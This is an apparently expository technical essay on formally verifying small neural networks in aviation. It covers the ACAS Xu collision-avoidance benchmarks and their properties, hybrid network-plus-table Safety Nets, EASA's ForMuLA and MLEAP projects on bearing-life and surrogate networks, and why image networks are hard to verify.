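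Most of these proofs concern a single pass through the network. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al.), a report on a sister competition, describes VNN-COMP as focused on such open-loop properties, whereas the sister competition deals with networks that control a physical system over time. The drone and safety-certificate benchmarks work around this limit by building a model of the physics into the network. In the drone benchmark, that model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate how the aircraft moves, so the proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

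## Aircraft collision avoidance: the most verified networks

Forty-five small networks that advise a drone how to turn away from another aircraft have been the field's standard test case since 2017. Frama-C's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for verification software, calls them a "de facto benchmark" because they have few inputs and a clear meaning. Every input is a physical measurement, and the properties to be verified draw on knowledge of the task. The best tools can now prove or disprove all of these properties, but the proofs cover very little of what the system has to do. The most recent proposal for making such networks safe does not use a verifier.

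### From a decision model to a table

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. ACAS X is a family of systems meant to replace it. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. The designers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a type of probabilistic model, and had a computer calculate the best advice for every situation in the model instead of writing each rule by hand.

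The model scores each outcome. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*, a near mid-air collision has a large negative value and an advisory has a small negative one, which discourages needless alerts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an order to turn. If the risk of collision is 1% without a turn and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 10 for staying on course and 1 + 1 = 2 for turning, so the system should advise a turn. If the other aircraft is further away and the risks are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.1, so it should not. Because the advice can change about once a second, the computer works backwards from the end of the encounter, using the best scores for later moments to calculate the earlier ones.

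The resulting table gives a score for every advisory at each point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest grid points and, with the help of a few extra rules, picks the advisory with the best score.

These tables are too big for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 study by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that the raw output of the calculation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The ACAS Xu table still exceeds 2 GB after developers thinned it out by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the scores. The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 take up less than 3 MB.

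There is no good evidence that any aircraft in service uses such networks. Irfan, Julian and colleagues wrote in 2020 that ACAS X makes its decisions with tables and that networks were "being explored". *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) still describes networks as one approach to the storage problem, and adds that aviation has no certification process for AI-based systems. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that "modern implementations compress the table using deep neural networks", but this conflicts with the research papers, which treat the networks as prototypes.

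The benchmark networks could hardly go into service now. They imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, and the standard for the system only appeared in December 2020. Under that standard, the system advises a turn towards a particular track angle and combines horizontal with vertical advice, whereas the networks can only choose between five fixed options.

### The ten properties and the first verifier

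Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, in radians from straight ahead
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. It selects which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds.

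Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU neuron as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. It then repairs the disagreements one at a time. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and ask whether y can reach 0.5. The search goes as follows:

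1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too small, Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. y is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well.
4. The neuron's input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0.

Everything is consistent, so x = 0.5 answers the question without any case splits. Reluplex splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after five failed repairs. On the collision avoidance networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and no general-purpose logic solver solved more than two.

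The real properties were much harder.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 |
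| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
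| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 6 |

The verdicts took about ten days of computation in total, not counting the timeouts. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. It monitored the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Even at the full 116 seconds per instance, the benchmark would have taken less than six hours. GPUs explain only part of this improvement, since nnenum found all 139 proofs without one. Case splitting is still essential. SuperSimple, the tool that never splits, found only 54 proofs.

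A counterexample in this benchmark rarely means that a network is dangerous. Violations of property 2 by 35 networks account for most of the 47 counterexamples, but the 2017 study reports that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, so the property was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 did expose a real fault, but it was the disagreement with the table that the developers already knew about.

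The competition also applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, which adds 15 instances that the 2017 study left out. For example, the study excluded from properties 3 and 4 three networks that handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. In those cases "clear of conflict" could well be the right advice, even though it violates the properties. Including these instances does no harm in a speed contest, but a safety engineer who counted the violations as faults would be misled.

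### What a proof covers

Property 3, which rules out "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, sounds like something a regulator would want. Its exact conditions are

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800,
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,
ψ ≥ 3.10,
v_own ≥ 980,
v_int ≥ 960,

and the requirement is

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

The intruder is thus within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and its heading is almost exactly opposite (π radians, about 3.14, would be exact).

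The aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. In most of the networks, τ is also long enough for the aircraft to pass each other before they lose vertical separation. The proof rules out an absurd output, but it does not show that the network would have given a useful warning 20 seconds earlier.

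The region is also tiny. Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs, and the box for property 3 makes up about one forty-millionth of that volume. For 40 of the 45 networks, the benchmark contains only properties 1 to 4, which together cover about 0.02% of the volume. Nearly all of that comes from properties 1 and 2, which only limit the score of "clear of conflict" and don't determine which advice the network gives. Volume is a crude measure because some situations matter far more than others, but a network could still satisfy all four properties and give terrible advice almost everywhere.

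Two much stronger claims would matter for safety: that the network gives the same advice as the table in every situation, and that aircraft following the advice stay apart. Proving the second requires a model of how both aircraft move, because each turn changes the next input, and researchers have studied it separately with closed-loop analysis. Agreement with the table would not prove it, since the table is only as good as the decision model behind it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* therefore examined the table-based system itself and looked for regions where its advice is provably safe.

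Developers had tested the table-based system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for networks. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* argues that networks of this kind cannot be certified for aircraft without exhaustive verification that they are safe.

Verifying properties closer to the safety goal can reveal more serious problems. Cofer (2023), in a presentation for Collins Aerospace, reports unintended behaviour in a collision avoidance network that a team studied with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. When the intruder was at the minimum distance, the drone did not turn away from it. This counterexample concerns the system's central purpose, and a developer could act on it without waiting for a complete proof.

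### Keeping the table where the network fails

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Mathieu Damour and colleagues sought full agreement with the table by combining imperfect networks with the parts of the table that the networks get wrong.

They cut the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values. Suppose the table advises "weak left" at every corner of a box. A verifier tries to prove that the network also advises "weak left" at every point inside. If it succeeds, the system can rely on the network there. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the system keeps the table entries for that box. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation falls in one of the stored boxes. If so, it uses the table. Otherwise, it runs the network.

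This is an unusually good use of a verifier because an undecided property only takes some extra memory, whereas elsewhere it would leave the safety argument incomplete. A sound tool is therefore good enough even if it is incomplete. The team first ran DeepPoly, a fast tool based on straight-line bounds, and used Reluplex and another slower solver only for the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a test of this approach on a reduced problem. The aircraft had already lost vertical separation (τ = 0), and their speeds were fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. That left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. The two best network designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and the system had to keep only 162 kB and 39 kB of table entries.

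The same study gives 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks themselves, which is hard to believe. A network with six layers of 50 neurons has about 13,300 constants, or 53 kB at four bytes each. In slides, Pagetti (2023), one of the designers, describes the saving from using networks as a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB. The 122 MB and 218 MB figures may be a mix-up between kilobytes and megabytes.

The fixed speeds are a more important limitation. A real system would have to handle every combination of speeds, and each additional input multiplies the number of boxes. If the designers divided each speed range into only ten intervals, they would have 100 times as many boxes, or about 30 million, for τ = 0 alone. The verifier could process them in parallel, but at a few seconds each, they would take years of total computing time.

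The design also led to an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies such an argument to ACAS Xu, based on a standard that a joint European and American working group was drafting. The table serves as the specification, so if the combined system matches the table everywhere, it meets its specification everywhere. The stored entries document each place where the network alone might not. The proofs therefore justify discarding most of the table. But the argument is a proposal, not an authority's approval, and it leaves the people who made the table to show that its advice is safe.

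### Checking every grid point

The DLR study keeps the combination of networks and table entries, which it calls a Safety Net, but replaces the verifier with exhaustive testing. It uses two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Their tables have a finite number of grid points, so the researchers ran the networks at every point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong.

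They also trained the networks on all of these points and kept none back for testing. The networks never receive a new input, because the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before using them. The only aim is to store a known table in as little space as possible, and even an inaccurate network is acceptable if there is room to store its exceptions.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
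| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

HCAS and VCAS would both fit into the 512 MB of memory on a current flight computer. On a workstation CPU, HCAS takes about 20 microseconds to produce an answer and VCAS takes about 46, far less than the one second available.

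*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* compares these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for a table-based ACAS X and reports reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS address a much smaller problem than the ACAS X table does. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points and VCAS has 36.5 million, so a plain list with one byte of advice per point would need 2.05 MiB and 34.8 MiB. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets and would give exactly the same advice. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, only modestly smaller than the plain list, so the networks offer little benefit at this scale.

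They might be worth having for the full system, but the exceptions could take up too much memory. The study estimates that a grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network. With 40 networks and the HCAS error rate of 0.35%, the system would need to store about 168 million exceptions. At 21 bytes each, enough for five coordinates and the advice, they would fill 3.5 GB, about seven times the memory of the flight computer. Better networks or tighter packing could reduce this. The researchers warn that their sizes don't indicate how large a certified system would be.

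Their claim about certification does not depend on size. They match the exhaustive check to eleven objectives in EASA's guidance, including verification against requirements and limits on how much worse a network may do on new data. They argue that a Safety Net satisfies the main objectives by construction, but EASA has not endorsed this reading.

### Proof between the points and proof at the points

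Damour and colleagues' proofs cover every point inside a box, so the network can take unrounded measurements, whereas the DLR check covers only the grid points. Between two grid points where a network correctly advises "left", it might advise "right", and the check would not detect it. This is harmless as long as inputs are rounded to the grid, because the network never receives a value in between. The DLR guarantee therefore depends on the rounding step, and an engineer who removed that step to get smoother advice would lose the guarantee.

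Rounding to the nearest grid point also introduces error. The HCAS grid has one point for every 9 degrees of direction, so the system can misplace the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, or almost 400 feet to the side at a distance of 5,000 feet. The original system avoids such jumps by interpolating between grid points, so a Safety Net can match the table at every grid point and still give different advice from the original system between them. However, MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, a guide to a commercial verification product, warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can lead to collisions. Even with a complete table, someone has to decide what the correct advice is between its entries, and then check by simulation or closed-loop analysis that the decision is safe.

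### When enumeration beats verification

If a system can receive only a finite number of inputs, testing all of them is a proof, so Dijkstra's warning that testing cannot show the absence of bugs does not apply. At the speeds the DLR researchers measured, a single processor could check all 38.6 million grid points of HCAS and VCAS in about half an hour. The full ACAS Xu grid, with 48 billion points across 40 networks, would take about 11 days at the HCAS speed, and a few dozen computers could check it overnight. Larger networks would take longer, but storage seems to be a tighter limit than checking time.

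Enumeration can also test the deployed program on the aircraft's own processor, so the result includes the rounding errors and compiler effects that make the program differ from the mathematical network. An assessor can understand the result without knowing bound propagation, and does not have to trust a complicated tool. Enumeration is the better choice for a network with three or four inputs, a rounding step that the engineers can justify, and a table of correct answers.

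Even without a table of correct answers, enumeration can still check simple properties, such as "never advise a strong turn in this region". It doesn't work when rounding would be too coarse or when there are too many inputs. With 41 values per input, three inputs give 68,921 combinations and five give 116 million. Ten inputs give about 10¹⁶, which would take a single processor roughly 8,500 years at 20 microseconds each. A verifier can handle a whole range of values at once, so it may still find a proof for networks that read dozens of sensor values, where enumeration is infeasible.

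## Bearing life and braking distance: small regression networks in aviation

Aviation companies are developing several networks whose sensor inputs have too many possible combinations to check one by one. Many are regression networks, which output a number, such as hours or metres, instead of a label. In April 2023 EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published the results of ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint project that tested verifiers on one such network. It seems to be the first detailed trial in which a regulator was a partner.

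### The bearing-life estimator

The network estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. Maintenance staff on the ground can use the estimate to replace parts according to their condition instead of on a fixed schedule. If the estimate is too low, the airline throws away a good bearing, and if it is too high, a worn one may stay in service.

Each input is a series of recent readings from several sensors. Ladner and colleagues describe three versions that Collins contributed to the annual competition, with 400 to 800 input values and 60,000 to 262,000 weights. They note that such an estimator could also inform pilots during flight, where an error would matter more.

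Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, translated requirements on the estimator into properties. The competition uses three types:

| Property | Requirement behind it | Range in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Stability or robustness | A disturbance in a few readings must not change the estimate much | 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% |
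| Monotonicity | More wear must never raise the predicted life | Shifts of 5% to 20% |
| If-then | Readings in a given range must give a life in the expected range | Several ranges of different widths |

Stability has the form

if |x′ − x| ≤ δ, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

so someone has to choose both numbers. A maintenance planner could set ε by saying how many hours of error are tolerable. EASA's draft guidance asks applicants to state such acceptable levels. The competition's range of 5% to 40% looks more like a way to vary the difficulty than a description of a particular sensor.

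Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, call stability and monotonicity "non-functional" requirements. A network that always predicts 100 hours would satisfy both but be useless. The if-then properties can catch this fault because they require a short predicted life when the readings come from a badly worn bearing. Of the three kinds of property, only these require an engineer to know roughly what the right answer is.

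### When more wear seems to add life

Monotonicity is the easiest of these requirements to justify, since a worn bearing does not repair itself. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a network reads a single wear level w between 0 and 10 and predicts the remaining life in hours as

L(w) = 100 − 10w + 12·ReLU(w − 6) − 12·ReLU(w − 7).

The predicted life falls by 10 hours per unit of wear, except between 6 and 7, where it rises by 2 hours. A tester who tries wear levels of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 gets 80, 60, 40, 32 and 12 hours. Each prediction is lower than the last, so the tester misses the rise to 42 hours at wear level 7.

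The full requirement covers every pair of wear levels. Kirov and colleagues replaced such global properties with local ones around the points in the test dataset, because existing tools handle local properties more efficiently. For example, at w = 6 with a shift of up to 20%, the verifier has to prove that L stays at or below 40 for every w from 6 to 7.2. It finds a counterexample at w = 7. It proves the corresponding properties at w = 2, 4 and 8.

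Suppose the test set had contained a reading of 5 instead of 6. A 20% shift from 5 reaches only 6, where the prediction is still falling. The verifier would prove the local property at 2, 4, 5 and 8, and the fault would go unnoticed. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to show that local properties can replace the global one, and to calculate how much this substitution can miss.

The gaps are much larger with hundreds of inputs. In the competition's robustness properties, at most 16 of the 400 or more inputs vary, while the others keep their recorded values. A loose sensor could easily affect more than 16 inputs by distorting every reading in the window.

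Within these limits, current tools have little trouble. The 2026 competition included 62 instances on the three networks, with an average time limit of just under six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved all but one instance in the whole group of benchmarks based on physical systems, so it solved at least 61 of these 62. However, its developers have been able to tune it to these networks since 2022.

Developers can also get monotonicity without a verifier. If all the weights in a ReLU network are zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output, and reversing the sign of the output gives a prediction that can never rise with wear. MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* presents networks that are monotonic by construction, including one that predicts the remaining life of engines. MathWorks sells software for this kind of work, but the mathematical guarantee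 doesn't depend on the vendor. The restriction may make the network less accurate, and it doesn't guarantee stability or the if-then properties. But a developer who needs only monotonicity should probably try it before trying to prove monotonicity for an unrestricted network.

### What EASA concluded

EASA concluded that formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include verifiers, can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key certification objectives, but that the tools' "scalability and applicability" needed further development. The 2026 results largely resolve the scalability concern for networks of this size, but proofs around test points still do not cover most of the operational design domain.

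EASA took the technique seriously enough to study it with Collins in ForMuLA, but no aircraft part received approval as a result. EASA's announcement refers to "efficient means of compliance", but its summary adds that the report recommends no specific methods or tools and argues partly from theory. Collins also wanted the technique to succeed. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation given a month later, listed "positioning Collins as a tech leader" among the project's goals.

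### The follow-up: MLEAP

EASA pursued the subject in Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year project with €1.475 million of EU funding that ended in May 2024. EASA gave the work to Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells a verifier called Saimple. They studied three aviation uses: transcribing air traffic control radio, spotting dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

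In the slides that EASA (2024) published from the closing event, most of the detailed verification results are for simpler practice problems. One problem used a network that recognises craters in greyscale images from space. For each of 1,312 images, the team tried to prove that small changes to all the pixels could not alter the label.

| Shape used to enclose the possible values | Proved at ±1 | Proved at ±2 |
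|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 1,129 (86%) | 72 (5%) |
| Polytopes (more general flat-sided shapes) | 1,212 (92%) | 157 (12%) |

In the slides, the team asks whether the collapse at ±2 reflects a limitation of the method or a real weakness of the network. Some of it must come from the method, since polytopes yield 85 proofs at ±2 that zonotopes miss. The cause of the rest is unclear because the team left a comparison with counterexample searches to future work, so a developer can't tell from this table whether to fix the network or use a better verifier.

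A more useful result came from a network that classifies heartbeats, each described by 188 measurements. The team measured how much each example could change before the network classified it differently, looked for outliers, and found a mislabelled example. Correcting the training data this way requires no complete proof, and it would help even if the verifier covered only a small part of the domain.

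For the aviation uses, the team used Saimple to calculate narrow ranges for the damage detector's confidence in some detections. It concluded that checking the radio transcriber against a specific disturbance, such as faster speech, was not enough, and it called for a more empirical approach. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), the summary of the final report, concludes that most properties that current technology can verify are local, and that global proofs are possible only in some cases with few inputs. It describes most tools as academic, with a few industrial products emerging. EASA concluded that formal methods can be used to check the stability of trained models but still scale poorly.

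MLEAP also looked for guarantees on generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on inputs that were not in its training data. The usual guarantees are statistical upper limits on the average error, given with a stated level of confidence and assuming that future inputs resemble the test data. Galibert and colleagues obtained precise limits for moderately sized networks but found the results for deep networks inconclusive. EASA judged that the methods tried on the practice problems gave no satisfactory limits, and described generalisation as a key condition for using AI in more critical systems.

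### Networks that replace a calculation

Nobody knows the correct remaining life of a bearing in service until it fails. A surrogate network, which imitates an existing calculation to save time or memory, is easier to judge because an engineer can run the original calculation and compare the results.

Caterina Urban, a researcher in program analysis, used surrogates for aircraft braking distance as the running example in a tutorial at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*. The tutorial covers abstract interpretation, a general technique for calculating with sets of values at once. Bound propagation is one form of it. A safety property limits the result of a single run of the network, for example by requiring the predicted distance to stay below a certain length. A hypersafety property compares the results of two or more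 runs, for example by requiring that a faster aircraft never gets a shorter braking distance. The rule about bearing wear has the same form.

Airbus has measured the stability of another surrogate, which predicts the stress in an aircraft part from the loads on it. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes a research prototype with 216 inputs, 81 outputs and two hidden layers. The property allows the loads to change by 5% and requires all the outputs to stay within set limits. The team checked it at 1,000 test points in three stages:

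1. A quick search looks for a counterexample.
2. If it finds none, bound propagation attempts a proof.
3. If the proof fails, an exact but slow optimisation program settles the question.

About 45% of the test points were unstable, and the quick search had already found all of them. The verifiers confirmed that it had missed none. Few points reached the slow third stage, so combining the methods also saved a lot of computing time.

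Because of this result, the team tried adding perturbed examples to the training data, and then built bound propagation into the training itself. Ducoffe reports that the second approach lowered the success rate of attacks on the five most troublesome outputs by 5–10% compared with the earlier models.

But an unstable surrogate can still be a good one. If the true stress changes sharply when the loads change by 5%, an accurate network's output must change sharply too, and training the network to be stable would make it wrong. Ducoffe's comparison includes models that are stable but inaccurate. A surrogate is mainly meant to match the original calculation, so a limit on the difference between the two would be stronger evidence than stability.

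### A proved limit on the error

Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace has presented a method for this. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, applies it to networks that approximate functions of a few inputs with known limits:

1. Divide the input space into regions.
2. For each region, state the property that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point.
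3. Try to prove each property with a solver based on abstract interpretation.
4. Where a proof fails, sample or generate more data, divide the region further and try again.

Since new data can be expensive, the method chooses the divisions so as to need as little of it as possible.

A toy version shows why the repeated division works. An aircraft that brakes at a constant 2 m/s² from a speed of v metres per second stops after v²/4 metres. Let the surrogate, for speeds from 40 to 80, be

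N(v) = 400 + 25(v − 40) + 10·ReLU(v − 60).

At 40, 60 and 80 it is exactly right, with distances of 400, 900 and 1,600 metres. If those were the only test points, the measured error would be zero. Between those points, its distances are up to 25 metres too high.

Suppose the requirement allows an error of 100 metres. Both functions rise with speed, so their lowest and highest values in any region are at its two ends. The error in a region is at most the network's highest value minus the formula's lowest, or the formula's highest minus the network's lowest, whichever is larger. Over the whole range, this limit is 1,600 − 400 = 1,200 metres, which is far too high to prove the requirement. With 16 regions, each 2.5 m/s wide, the proof succeeds in 11 and fails in five. For instance, between 70 and 72.5 m/s the network reaches 1,337.5 metres and the formula starts at 1,225, so the limit is 112.5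 metres. Splitting each of the five failed regions in half gives ten smaller regions with limits below 70 metres, which completes the proof with 21 regions.

Using smaller regions tightened the calculated bound without changing the network. To prove a limit of 30 metres, close to the true worst case of 25, the same crude method would need a few hundred regions. A real requirement would probably also treat overestimates and underestimates differently, since overestimating the braking distance is inconvenient, while underestimating it could send an aircraft off the end of the runway.

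The example depends on knowing the formula between the test points. If the original is a large computer program, each run gives the correct answer at a single point. To cover the points in between, the engineers need to know something else about the program, such as that its output always rises with speed or never changes faster than a certain rate. If that assumption is wrong, the proved limit is wrong too. This assumption is weaker than the statistical one because it concerns a calculation that the engineers wrote and can study, and it does not depend on which conditions future flights will meet. The proved limit also applies to the worst case rather than the average.

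### How many uses are this favourable?

The method needs few inputs because the number of regions multiplies with each one, as the number of boxes does in collision avoidance. Dividing each of five inputs into 16 intervals gives about a million regions, which would take 29 hours to check at a tenth of a second each. For the smallest bearing-life network, halving the range of each of the 400 inputs once would give about 10¹²⁰ regions. The method also needs known minimum and maximum values for each input, to define the full space to divide, and a reference function, to define the error to limit. The bearing estimator has measured inputs but lacks the other advantages, so its proofs are only local.

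Nobody seems to have counted how many proposed aviation networks meet all these conditions. Of MLEAP's three aviation uses, only collision avoidance comes close. Cofer's chart of possible applications includes some that plausibly need only a few measured inputs (fuel measurement, choice of flight level and collision avoidance) and others that rely on cameras (defect inspection, landing and crew monitoring). These are examples, not a survey, so they can't be used to estimate the percentage of networks that qualify.

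Cofer argues that networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs could qualify even for the most critical functions, given a rigorous development process and a justification that they do nothing unintended. That justification could be a formal proof, traditional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense test data. Cofer suggests that testing against the requirements may be nearly enough for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Verification tools are therefore most useful for functions that are both simple and critical.

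Cofer also notes that machine learning is not strictly necessary for the simple functions, because alternatives exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. As with the collision avoidance tables, the manufacturer can fall back on the original calculation if a proof fails. Networks are most valuable for interpreting camera images, which Cofer considers the hardest task to verify because the networks are so large and the requirements are so hard to write down.

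## Image networks and the limits of scale

Verifiers have become much better at handling the large networks that interpret camera images. The other difficulty Cofer raised, writing down the requirements, is harder to solve because someone must still define a property worth proving, however fast the tool is.

### Parameter counts say little about difficulty

VGG16, a network that classifies photographs, has 138 million parameters (weights and other constants). In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG16 benchmark, but it solved only 123 of 200 instances on vision transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. The table gives its results on these and other benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues' published data.

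| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
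| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The comparison is somewhat skewed against the transformers because their benchmark leaves out the easy proofs. But the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves them out too, and the tool still did better there, on networks with at least 30 times as many parameters.

The VGG16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Fifteen of the 18 proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds. The other three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds, close to the 20-minute limit, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved none of those three. The slow proofs may be for the properties that let many pixels change, but Ladner and colleagues don't report times by number of pixels. They also give no perturbation radius for the benchmark, so although α,β-CROWN can verify some properties of VGG16, we don't know how much noise the proofs cover.

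The lattice networks are an even clearer case of a misleading parameter count. Each one combines at most 64 linear functions by taking minimums and maximums. A linear function of two inputs has three constants, so at most 192 numbers and a list of which functions to combine describe each network. The network reaches 67 million parameters only because the proposer wrote it in a standard layered form that most tools accept, which fills the weight tables with zeros. With only two inputs, even sampling works well. SobolBox, which samples the network and searches near the highest and lowest outputs, gave the right answer on all 32 instances, although its method cannot prove anything.

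### What makes an image network hard to verify

The difficulty comes mostly from unstable neurons, and their number depends on how many inputs can change and by how much.

Suppose a neuron in the first layer of an image network reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values. Each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the neuron's input is 0.05 for the original photograph. If every value in the patch can change by up to ε, the neuron's input can change by up to 27 × 0.1 × ε = 2.7ε.

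| What may change | Largest change in the neuron's input | Can the neuron switch off? |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 values, by 1/255 | 0.011 | no |
| All 27 values, by 8/255 | 0.085 | yes |
| One value, by 8/255 | 0.003 | no |

A network with millions of neurons can therefore have few unstable ones if the property allows only tiny changes to the input, or changes in only a few places. The ranges also widen from layer to layer, so a deep network can have stable neurons near the input and many unstable ones near the output.

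Operations other than ReLU add difficulties of their own. Max pooling, which VGG16 uses, keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. For two values, this is a ReLU in disguise:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

When a unit outputs the larger of two values, the tool has to split it only if either value could be the larger one. Splitting a ReLU neuron leaves two straight lines, which the tool can represent exactly. Sigmoid and tanh, two older alternatives to ReLU, are curves, so splitting their range leaves shorter curves and some slack always remains.

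Transformers are even harder to verify because they multiply varying quantities. An attention head computes weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average other values. Suppose there are two weights, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and both values are 10. The average must be 10, but interval arithmetic ignores that the weights add up to 1, so it allows anything from 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 12. Better methods reduce this imprecision, but it recurs in every head and layer.

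How much these operations limit verification in practice depends on the tool. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight verifiers from 2022 or earlier on 79 published image networks, using default settings and a perturbation radius of 0.012, or about 3/255. On MNIST networks with plain ReLU neurons, at least one of the three GPU tools settled 92% of the instances. On those that also had max pooling, the figure was 32%, though these were different networks, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. On MNIST networks with tanh neurons, two GPU tools together settled 319 of 600 instances, while VeriNet, which runs on a CPU, settled 556.

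### Are large networks out of reach?

Some recent papers still describe verification as limited to very small networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), for example, calls it computationally intractable for networks "exceeding a few thousand neurons". This is wrong as a general statement, since VGG16 has more than 13 million neurons.

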